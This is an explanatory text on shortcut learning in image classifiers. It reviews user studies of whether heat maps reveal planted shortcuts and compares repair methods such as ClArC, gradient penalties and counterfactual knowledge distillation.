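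Other shifts are harder to handle. When Kindermans and colleagues added a faint checkerboard to every digit and adjusted the biases, the checkerboard appeared in the maps from integrated gradients even with a black baseline. They also chose a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. Adding the same pattern to the baseline would fix it, but only someone who knew about the pattern could do that. PatternAttribution, an LRP-like method that chooses its reference from correlations in the data, was unaffected in every test. It uses the same idea as the correction for suppressors and also assigns zero to the suppressor in the two-input example.

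Anyone who looked at the map would notice the cat, but Sarpong and Commey report that people can also make maps look harmless while barely changing the model's predictions.

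## Do heat maps help people find a shortcut they did not suspect?

Heat maps can make people doubt a model that relies on a hidden shortcut, but in most experiments they haven't led people to reject the model. Successful audits can't show how often heat maps help, because auditors who miss a shortcut have nothing to report. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and test whether someone who hasn't been told about the shortcut can find it using the maps.

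### Quality control for dog classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in a set of photographs against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy. The researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, with a reference map based on the background alone. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.78 and 0.98, so the maps reflected the planted shortcut.

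They then asked 54 people, most of them with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. In the shortcut model's training data, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. The average ratings were:

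| Heat map | Sound model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Testers clearly preferred the sound model to the shortcut model when shown gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but rated the shortcut model slightly higher when shown integrated gradients. Most noticed that the shortcut model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected models with shuffled training labels or a randomised last layer more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The paper doesn't describe a group that saw only the predictions, so it is unclear how much the maps contributed.

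Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) also dispute the reference map in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They found that a network trained on the bird and dog images could reach high accuracy from the animals alone or from the backgrounds alone. A faithful map might therefore highlight both.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a group without explanations and varied what participants knew. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as a shortcut model if adding this signal to images from other classes changed its prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as a sound model if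 this happened no more than 10% of the time.

In the user study, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same scale as before. About half had trained a model themselves. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw the training images with the most influence on a prediction. A further condition used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as floppy ears or a hospital tag. The median ratings were:

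| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for uninformed participants, and that only TCAV led informed ones to reject the shortcut model. But uninformed participants with SmoothGrad gave the shortcut model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, while those without explanations rated the two equally. That difference could be enough to prompt a closer look, though not to stop a deployment. The medians are coarse, however, and informed participants without explanations even rated the shortcut model above the sound one.

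The researchers also measured the maps directly. For hand X-rays with a tag, the shortcut model's maps had an SSIM of 0.65 to 0.81 with a map that highlights only the tag. With a blurred background instead of a tag, the corresponding values were 0.13 to 0.21, which supports the paper's claim that blur is hard to detect even for someone who suspects it. However, another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for blur, using a measure that the paper doesn't define.

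To simulate a developer who has no images with the tag, they compared the two models' maps of clean images. For three of the four attribution methods, the SSIM on hand X-rays was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's own guideline. So the maps differed, but a developer with only one model has nothing to compare its maps with, and the maps of two sound networks might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from sound and shortcut models, and argues that some methods may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. But a person might not notice a difference that a program can measure.

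A demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a course text, suggests that heat maps can sometimes reveal a shortcut even in images that don't contain it. Its network had learned to associate a white square in the corner with "automobile", and was 98% accurate on test images with the square but 63% accurate on those without it. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was in the corner for every image with the square and for 92% of those without it. For gradient maps, the figures were 96% and 56%. A developer might well wonder why the maps keep highlighting an empty corner. But this was one network with an artificial marker in a fixed place, and a real tag may appear anywhere in an image.

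### False alarms on sound models

A map can also make a sound model look faulty. The 2022 study added tags to images and compared both models' maps with the map that highlights only the tag:

| Method | Hands, shortcut model | Hands, sound model | Dogs, shortcut model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
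| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the two models had similar values, and with the gradient, the sound model's value was higher. A developer who saw a bright tag on such a map could easily blame the wrong model. TCAV gave false alarms less often.

These values may overstate the problem. The tag rarely changes a sound model's predicted class, but it may still affect the model's scores, and if it does, some attribution to the tag is correct. SSIM also increases when both maps are blank in the same areas, and the reference map is blank everywhere except at the tag. Removing the tag and recording the prediction would distinguish the two models better than either map.

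Yang (2019) also reported in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that some attribution methods produce more false positives than others. Zhou and colleagues also dispute what that benchmark counts as correct, because a model can ignore a feature that predicts the label if another feature predicts it equally well.

### Making the shortcut the only clue

To avoid such disputes, Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned new labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered the images that had one of the labels by adding a watermark or noise, or by changing the blur, brightness or hue in part of the image. Any network that did much better than guessing had to use the alteration.

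They trained 100 networks of the ResNet-34 type, and 70% of them reached more than 95% accuracy. For these, they measured the share of the attribution that fell inside the region F where alterations could occur:

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i. A correct map would have a share close to 100%. Of the five methods (SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME), SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would get 40%, so SHAP was only about halfway between a random map and a correct one.

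The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This matters because a network can recognise the unmarked class by the missing watermark, just as the apple network could recognise an unbruised apple by the missing shadow. SHAP also detected faint watermarks less well than obvious ones, although people need the most help with the faint ones.

The measure is stricter than an audit requires. Many weak scores scattered over the image can add up to more than the scores on a bright watermark, even though a person would see the watermark at once. The study didn't test whether people notice it. It recommends that, before an audit, developers train a model that must use a known feature and check whether their chosen method highlights it.

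The researchers did the same with beer reviews. They assigned labels at random and changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The networks were over 97% accurate, so they must have used the articles. But the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 10.3% of the attention weight on average.

### Learning to predict a model

The most encouraging user study is by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. It involved 1,150 people recruited online and three classification tasks. In one task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by their background, such as snow or grass. Participants saw five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps. They then had to predict the network's answers for seven new images without maps. After three such rounds, their accuracy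 was:

| Heat map during training | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% |
| A map that ignores the network | 61.4% |

Over the three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad each improved people's performance significantly. The maps evidently helped them learn a rule based on the background. But the network was wrong about half the images they saw, which gave them a reason to look for a strange rule, and someone auditing an accurate model would not have that reason.

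The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also helped people predict how a network sorted leaves into two plant families. No method helped with a network that confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map is less useful when it highlights similar-looking regions in both classes, because people then need to know what the network responds to in those regions, as well as where they are. Their evidence is a correlation across only three tasks, but their explanation fits the problem that CRP is meant to solve. They also found that methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people.

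Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users to judge whether a classifier's answers were right. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a program that accepted only answers above a confidence threshold was correct in 80.8% of cases. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and the best group shown heat maps reached 88.8%. But maps of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier, also helped people do better than the threshold program. Some of the benefit may therefore come from directing attention to the object.

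For dog breeds, people with heat maps did worse than the threshold alone. Showing people three similar training images gave 82.9% correct, compared with 81.1% for the threshold. In a separate test with 11 machine-learning researchers, those who saw similar images were right in 76.7% of cases, and those who saw Grad-CAM maps in 68.0%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't plant a shortcut. They tested whether people could recognise wrong answers, which is a different task from noticing that a network reached a right answer for a bad reason.

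*HIVE* (2021) tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations increased trust even when the prediction was wrong, and didn't help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study asked for overly fine ratings and presented some explanations differently from how the classifiers use them. The objection concerns classifiers that compare an image with learned examples, so it doesn't affect the Grad-CAM result.

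### Studies with clinicians

Some studies have tested explanations on clinicians, who are closer to the people who would use heat maps in practice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of user studies, rated only eight, or about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. The last increase wasn't statistically significant, and because the conditions came in a fixed order, practice could explain some of the gains.

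Another of the eight studies assigned 118 non-experts to LRP, LIME or counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the prediction to change. The counterfactual group scored higher on questionnaires about understanding, trust and satisfaction. These scores measure the plausibility of the explanations rather than their faithfulness.

In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. For one patient with Noonan syndrome, those who saw heat maps improved more than those who saw only the AI's correct prediction. An expert explained that the map drew attention to the slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. So the map helped because it agreed with medical knowledge, whereas a map of a shortcut would conflict with it. The participants also used the terms for two kinds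 of explanation interchangeably, which suggests they didn't distinguish between them.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports a benefit for six ophthalmologists screening for eye disease caused by diabetes. Its classifier scores small patches of the image separately, and the doctors saw boxes around the patches with the most evidence. Three of the six co-authored the study, so the result needs independent confirmation.

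A change in diagnostic accuracy doesn't show whether clinicians would notice that an AI relies on a hospital tag. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* recommends that studies with clinicians also measure whether the clinicians detect errors. Of the studies it surveyed, ten included an assessment by experts or readers, and only three evaluated clinical usefulness.

### Patterns across many images

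Developers of newer tools can reply that most of these experiments showed people individual maps. A bright corner is harder to dismiss as noise when it appears in 300 of 1,000 maps than when it appears in one. SpRAy can show such a pattern by clustering the maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into meaningful regions, averages the attribution in each, and collects the results in a table for the whole dataset. It reports detecting shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps by where the relevant features lie, for cases where a developer doesn't know the shortcuts and they vary from image to image.

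Even when a program detects a planted pattern, a person still has to recognise it as a shortcut. Tests of concept-level tools with people are not encouraging. TCAV did no better than SmoothGrad with the uninformed participants of the 2022 study. Colin and colleagues also describe an experiment in which users had to identify the features that biased a classifier of artificial images. Users who saw concept-based or counterfactual explanations did no better than those who saw none. Neither experiment included a tool that clusters heat maps.

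In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked suspicious concepts in models that base their predictions on concepts or typical image parts. But they had learned about shortcuts beforehand, much as the participants in the CRP study knew to look for a black border.

Automatic tools can also miss a shortcut before anyone sees the results. Adebayo and colleagues examined ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts, so the user doesn't have to think of the concepts first. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

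## Can a shortcut be removed once it has been found?

Developers can often weaken a shortcut, but a repair may damage legitimate features, and biased data make it hard to tell which has happened. The most reliable remedy is better data. The fruit packer could move the lamp, photograph the apples again and retrain the network. A hospital usually can't repeat its scans. It could delete the images that contain the confounder, but it would lose the useful information in them. If the fruit packer deleted every photograph with a shadow, no photographs of bruised apples would remain. Researchers have therefore developed repairs that change the training procedure, the network or the existing images.

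### Penalising attributions

If a heat map is bright where it should be blank, a developer can train the network to make it darker there. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this with gradients. A person marks the irrelevant inputs of training example n with Aₙᵢ = 1 and all the others with 0. Besides the usual terms, training then minimises

λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂(Σₖ log pₙₖ)/∂xₙᵢ)²

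Here pₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Ross and colleagues ran one test on handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner. The square's shade depended on the digit during training but was random during testing. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% for ordinary digits. They report that the penalty overcame the problem.

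In another test, two rules predicted the label of small coloured images equally well, one based on the four corner pixels and the other on three pixels at the top. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but switched to the other when training penalised them for relying on the corners. This required marking the corners on about 1,000 images, or on only 50 if every training step included marked images.

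The switch also shows that a network penalised for using one shortcut may learn another. If the packer's bruised apples also lay on a darker tray, a network that could no longer use the shadow might use the tray. Ross and colleagues use this tendency to search for different strategies. They penalise whatever the last network relied on, train a new one, and repeat until accuracy falls. An expert can then choose among the networks. On the coloured images, this method produced one network for each rule and a third that did no better than guessing.

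A penalty on gradients can also fail to remove the shortcut, because a network can rely on a feature whose gradient is almost zero, as on the flat part of the function in the first section. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, add that a better map doesn't guarantee a better model, because people can manipulate heat maps. The penalty also requires the shortcut to have a specific location in the image, which blur and colour casts don't have.

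### Projecting out a direction

Anders and colleagues propose class artifact compensation (ClArC), which works on the activations in one layer. An image's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Using images of a single class, ClArC trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the confounder from those of images without it. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v that should encode the confounder. TCAV uses the same kind of direction.

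The projective version, P-ClArC, then inserts an extra step after the layer:

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

Here a is the vector of activations, I is the identity matrix, and z is the average activation vector of the images without the confounder. The first term removes the part of a that lies along v, and the second replaces it with the corresponding part of z.

For example, suppose a layer has one neuron for bruises and one for shadows. The score is 2a₁ + 2a₂ − 1, and the network answers "bruised" if it is positive. Suppose also that the packer has some photographs of bruised apples without the shadow, since ClArC needs both kinds. Their average is z = (1, 0), and the correct direction is v = (0, 1). If the apples with the shadow happened to have larger bruises, the estimated direction might instead be (0.6, 0.8):

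| Apple | Activations | Original score | Score with v = (0, 1) | Score with v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruised, shadow | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Bruised, no shadow | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unbruised, shadow | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.44 |
| Unbruised, no shadow | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0.68 |

The original network misclassifies only the unbruised apple with the shadow, and the correct projection fixes this mistake. Projecting out the tilted direction also removes most of the effect of a bruise, so the network classifies all four apples as bruised.

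Projection can improve generalisation, but only if the network has already learned other useful features. It helps in the example because the network already detects bruises, and it wouldn't help a network that had learned only the shadow. Anders and colleagues are too strict when they say that projection can't improve generalisation because the network has no chance to learn other features.

The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the confounder to images of other classes and continues training, so that the confounder no longer predicts one class. Anders and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a pattern of jigsaw pieces that the network associated with the class "jigsaw puzzle". When they added the pattern to every validation image, an ordinary network's accuracy collapsed, while the repaired network reached about 50%. The same repair made almost no difference for a watermark on images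 of garbage trucks.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a later variant, RR-ClArC, which penalises the network's sensitivity to the direction:

(∇ₐf · v)²

In the apple example, the gradient of the score is (2, 2), so with v = (0, 1) the penalty is 2² = 4. Further training lowers the penalty by making the later layers less sensitive to the shadow. Like the penalty of Ross and colleagues, it can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off, but it doesn't require the confounder to have a location. It can also be limited to certain classes, which is useful if a feature is a confounder for one class and real evidence for another.

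### The repair of a skin-lesion classifier

Anders and colleagues applied P-ClArC to the coloured patches in skin images. They trained VGG-16 on ISIC 2019, and it correctly classified 82% of the images in a held-out tenth of the dataset. The patches occurred only in the class of ordinary moles, so the researchers computed the direction from images of moles with and without patches.

They first checked whether the network used the direction. Adding it to every image's activations in layer 10, a late layer, raised the average probability of "mole" from 0.51 to 0.94 and lowered that of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11. The network evidently uses this direction as evidence for a mole. They then applied the projection to the altered activations. In layer 4, adding the direction had lowered the probability of the correct class to 0.30, and the projection brought it back to 0.96. The projection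 worked similarly well in layer 10.

This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. Since v has length 1, h(a + cv) equals h(a) for any number c, so the projection cancels any change along v, even if v has nothing to do with patches. At the input layer, adding the direction didn't make "mole" more likely, yet the projection still raised the probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83. The recovery shows that the projection did little harm to the average prediction, but the researchers measured this mostly on images the network had seen in training.

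The evidence that v encodes the patches comes from LRP maps of three example images. In layer 10, the direction responded to the patches, and the projection moved relevance from the patches to the mole. In layer 4, the mole often lost relevance too. A more direct test would be to copy patches into images of malignant lesions, as Nauta and colleagues did, and count how many of these images the network classifies as benign before and after the repair.

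### What else the projection removes

Another case from the same study shows how a projection can damage legitimate features. Some ImageNet photographs of stoles, a kind of shawl, have rounded corners, but these photographs always show the same person in the same blue stole, so example images can't separate the corners from the stole. When Anders and colleagues applied the projection in layer 10, the stole lost relevance and the corners gained some.

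They also tried to stop a network that classified faces as male or female from using shirt collars as evidence for "male". The direction seems to have included uncovered ears, which often appear with collars. After they added the direction and projected it out again, the average probability of "male" was 0.40, compared with 0.51 originally. The projection caused more errors than it corrected, so overall accuracy fell. Because the direction came only from male faces, the projection also worked less well on women, and in some images of women the collar became more relevant.

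### Adding counterexamples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds training images that contradict the shortcut. Bender and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). A generative model makes a small, realistic change to a training image so that the network's prediction changes. A teacher, such as a human expert, then decides whether the true class has changed too.

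Suppose the generator removes the shadow from a photograph of a bruised apple, and the network now classifies the apple as unbruised. The bruise is still there, so the teacher labels the image "bruised", and it is added to the training data with that label. This provides an example of the missing group, bruised apples without a shadow. If the generator had removed the bruise instead, the teacher would also have labelled the image "unbruised". The original method adds such images too, with their new label, whereas Delzer and Bender discard them.

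CFKD doesn't need to know in advance which images contain the confounder, and can work even if the confounder predicts the label perfectly. But the generator must produce convincing images, and the teacher must judge many of them. With four altered versions of each of 1,000 images, the number Delzer and Bender used in most of their tests, the teacher has up to 4,000 images to judge. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a faster generator, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) lets presorted groups of images replace the human teacher. Even with these changes, someone still has to know which feature is correct.

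### Pruning without knowing the shortcut

All these repairs require someone to recognise the confounder or the correct feature. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the case in which a user receives a network from someone else and sees nothing wrong on their own data. Its method keeps the strategies that appear in explanations of the user's data and reduces the network's response to everything else. This is a form of soft pruning, which shrinks parts of the network instead of deleting them.

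Suppose a second packing plant, without the lamp, takes over the first plant's network. The second plant's photographs don't contain the shadow, so pruning would weaken the shadow detector even if nobody knew it existed. Pruning could also weaken the detector for a rare kind of bruise that the second plant hasn't photographed yet. If the second plant had a similar lamp, the shortcut would look like a normal strategy, and pruning would leave it in place.

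### Five repairs compared

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD with two methods that don't use explanations. Both of these methods group images by class and confounder, so that bruised apples without a shadow are one group. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives more weight in training to groups on which the network does badly.

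They applied the methods to ResNet-18 networks trained on five image collections:

- Squares: artificial images in which the network must judge the brightness of a small square, with the background's brightness as the confounder.
- Smiling: faces with a watermark that is usually more opaque on smiling faces.
- Blond: faces classified by hair colour, with gender as the confounder.
- Camelyon17: tissue samples with or without breast cancer, with the hospital's colour cast as the confounder.
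- Follicles: ovarian follicles classified by stage, with size as the confounder.

The first four datasets came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the confounder predicted the class for 98% of the images. In the asymmetric version, one value of the confounder appeared in 98% of one class and half of the other. Each of these eight datasets had 1,000 images, with only 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. Follicles kept its natural distribution, with at least 93 training images per group.

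The table gives the average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups, in percent. The methods that needed group labels received the true ones. The last row is the mean of the nine results above it.

| Data | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 52.1 | 61.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
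| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 64.0 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 79.2 |
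| Mean | 64.7 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases and second in two. On asymmetric Camelyon17 it didn't help, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender couldn't determine the cause, because the altered tissue images looked plausible to them and they lacked the expertise to judge further. CFKD's lead is smaller when measured by worst-group accuracy, where it was best in four cases and RR-ClArC in three.

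The comparison favours CFKD in several ways. Bender helped devise the method. Its teacher, standing in for an expert, was a network trained on unbiased data, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. The other methods had true group labels instead, which are also hard to get. DFR is meant to use images held out from training, but here it reused training images, most of which the network already classified correctly, so it had little left to learn from them. DFR came within about one percentage point of CFKD on Follicles, where it had more images and the network still misclassified some of them. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already biased.

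Delzer and Bender also repeated the tests with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters heat maps. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and even these often required sorting by hand. CFKD needs no group labels, so its results stay the same. The average group accuracies for the other methods were:

| Data | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 76.1 | 86.8 | 52.1 | 64.2 |
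| Squares, asymmetric | 76.2 | 90.4 | 68.8 | 76.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 64.6 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 76.5 | 75.8 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| Follicles | 78.3 | 68.8 | 76.1 | 73.5 |

Most results were worse with the less accurate labels than with true labels, and on Follicles RR-ClArC left the network worse than before the repair. But on symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC's result improved from 79.6% with true labels to 86.8% with the less accurate ones. Less accurate labels shouldn't help, so differences of several percentage points may be due to chance.

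### Checking a repair with biased data

Much of this variation comes from choosing between versions of a repair. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have many settings, such as the layer, and Delzer and Bender chose those with the best average group accuracy on the validation images. When a minority group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, layer 1 did best on the validation images, but layer 6 did best on the test images. On Follicles, a different way of estimating the direction would have given 81.1% instead of 76.6%, but this didn't show in the validation results.

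Ordinary test accuracy isn't enough to tell whether a repair worked. Anders and colleagues expect it to fall after a successful repair, because the network loses a clue that works on the biased test data, but it would also fall if the repair had damaged a legitimate feature. A new heat map is weak evidence too if the repair trained the network to produce a darker map in the marked region.

A second shortcut can also remain in the data. While looking for the colour cast in Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender noticed that black bars covered part of some images, and that in the symmetric version all of these images belonged to the healthy class. In Blond, SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features, so they couldn't test whether the repaired networks relied on them.

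The packer can check a repair by photographing unbruised apples with the shadow and bruised ones without it. If the network classifies 80% of 100 such photographs correctly, the standard error is 4 percentage points. These photographs would also be the best material for retraining the network, but the packer would then need new ones for the test.
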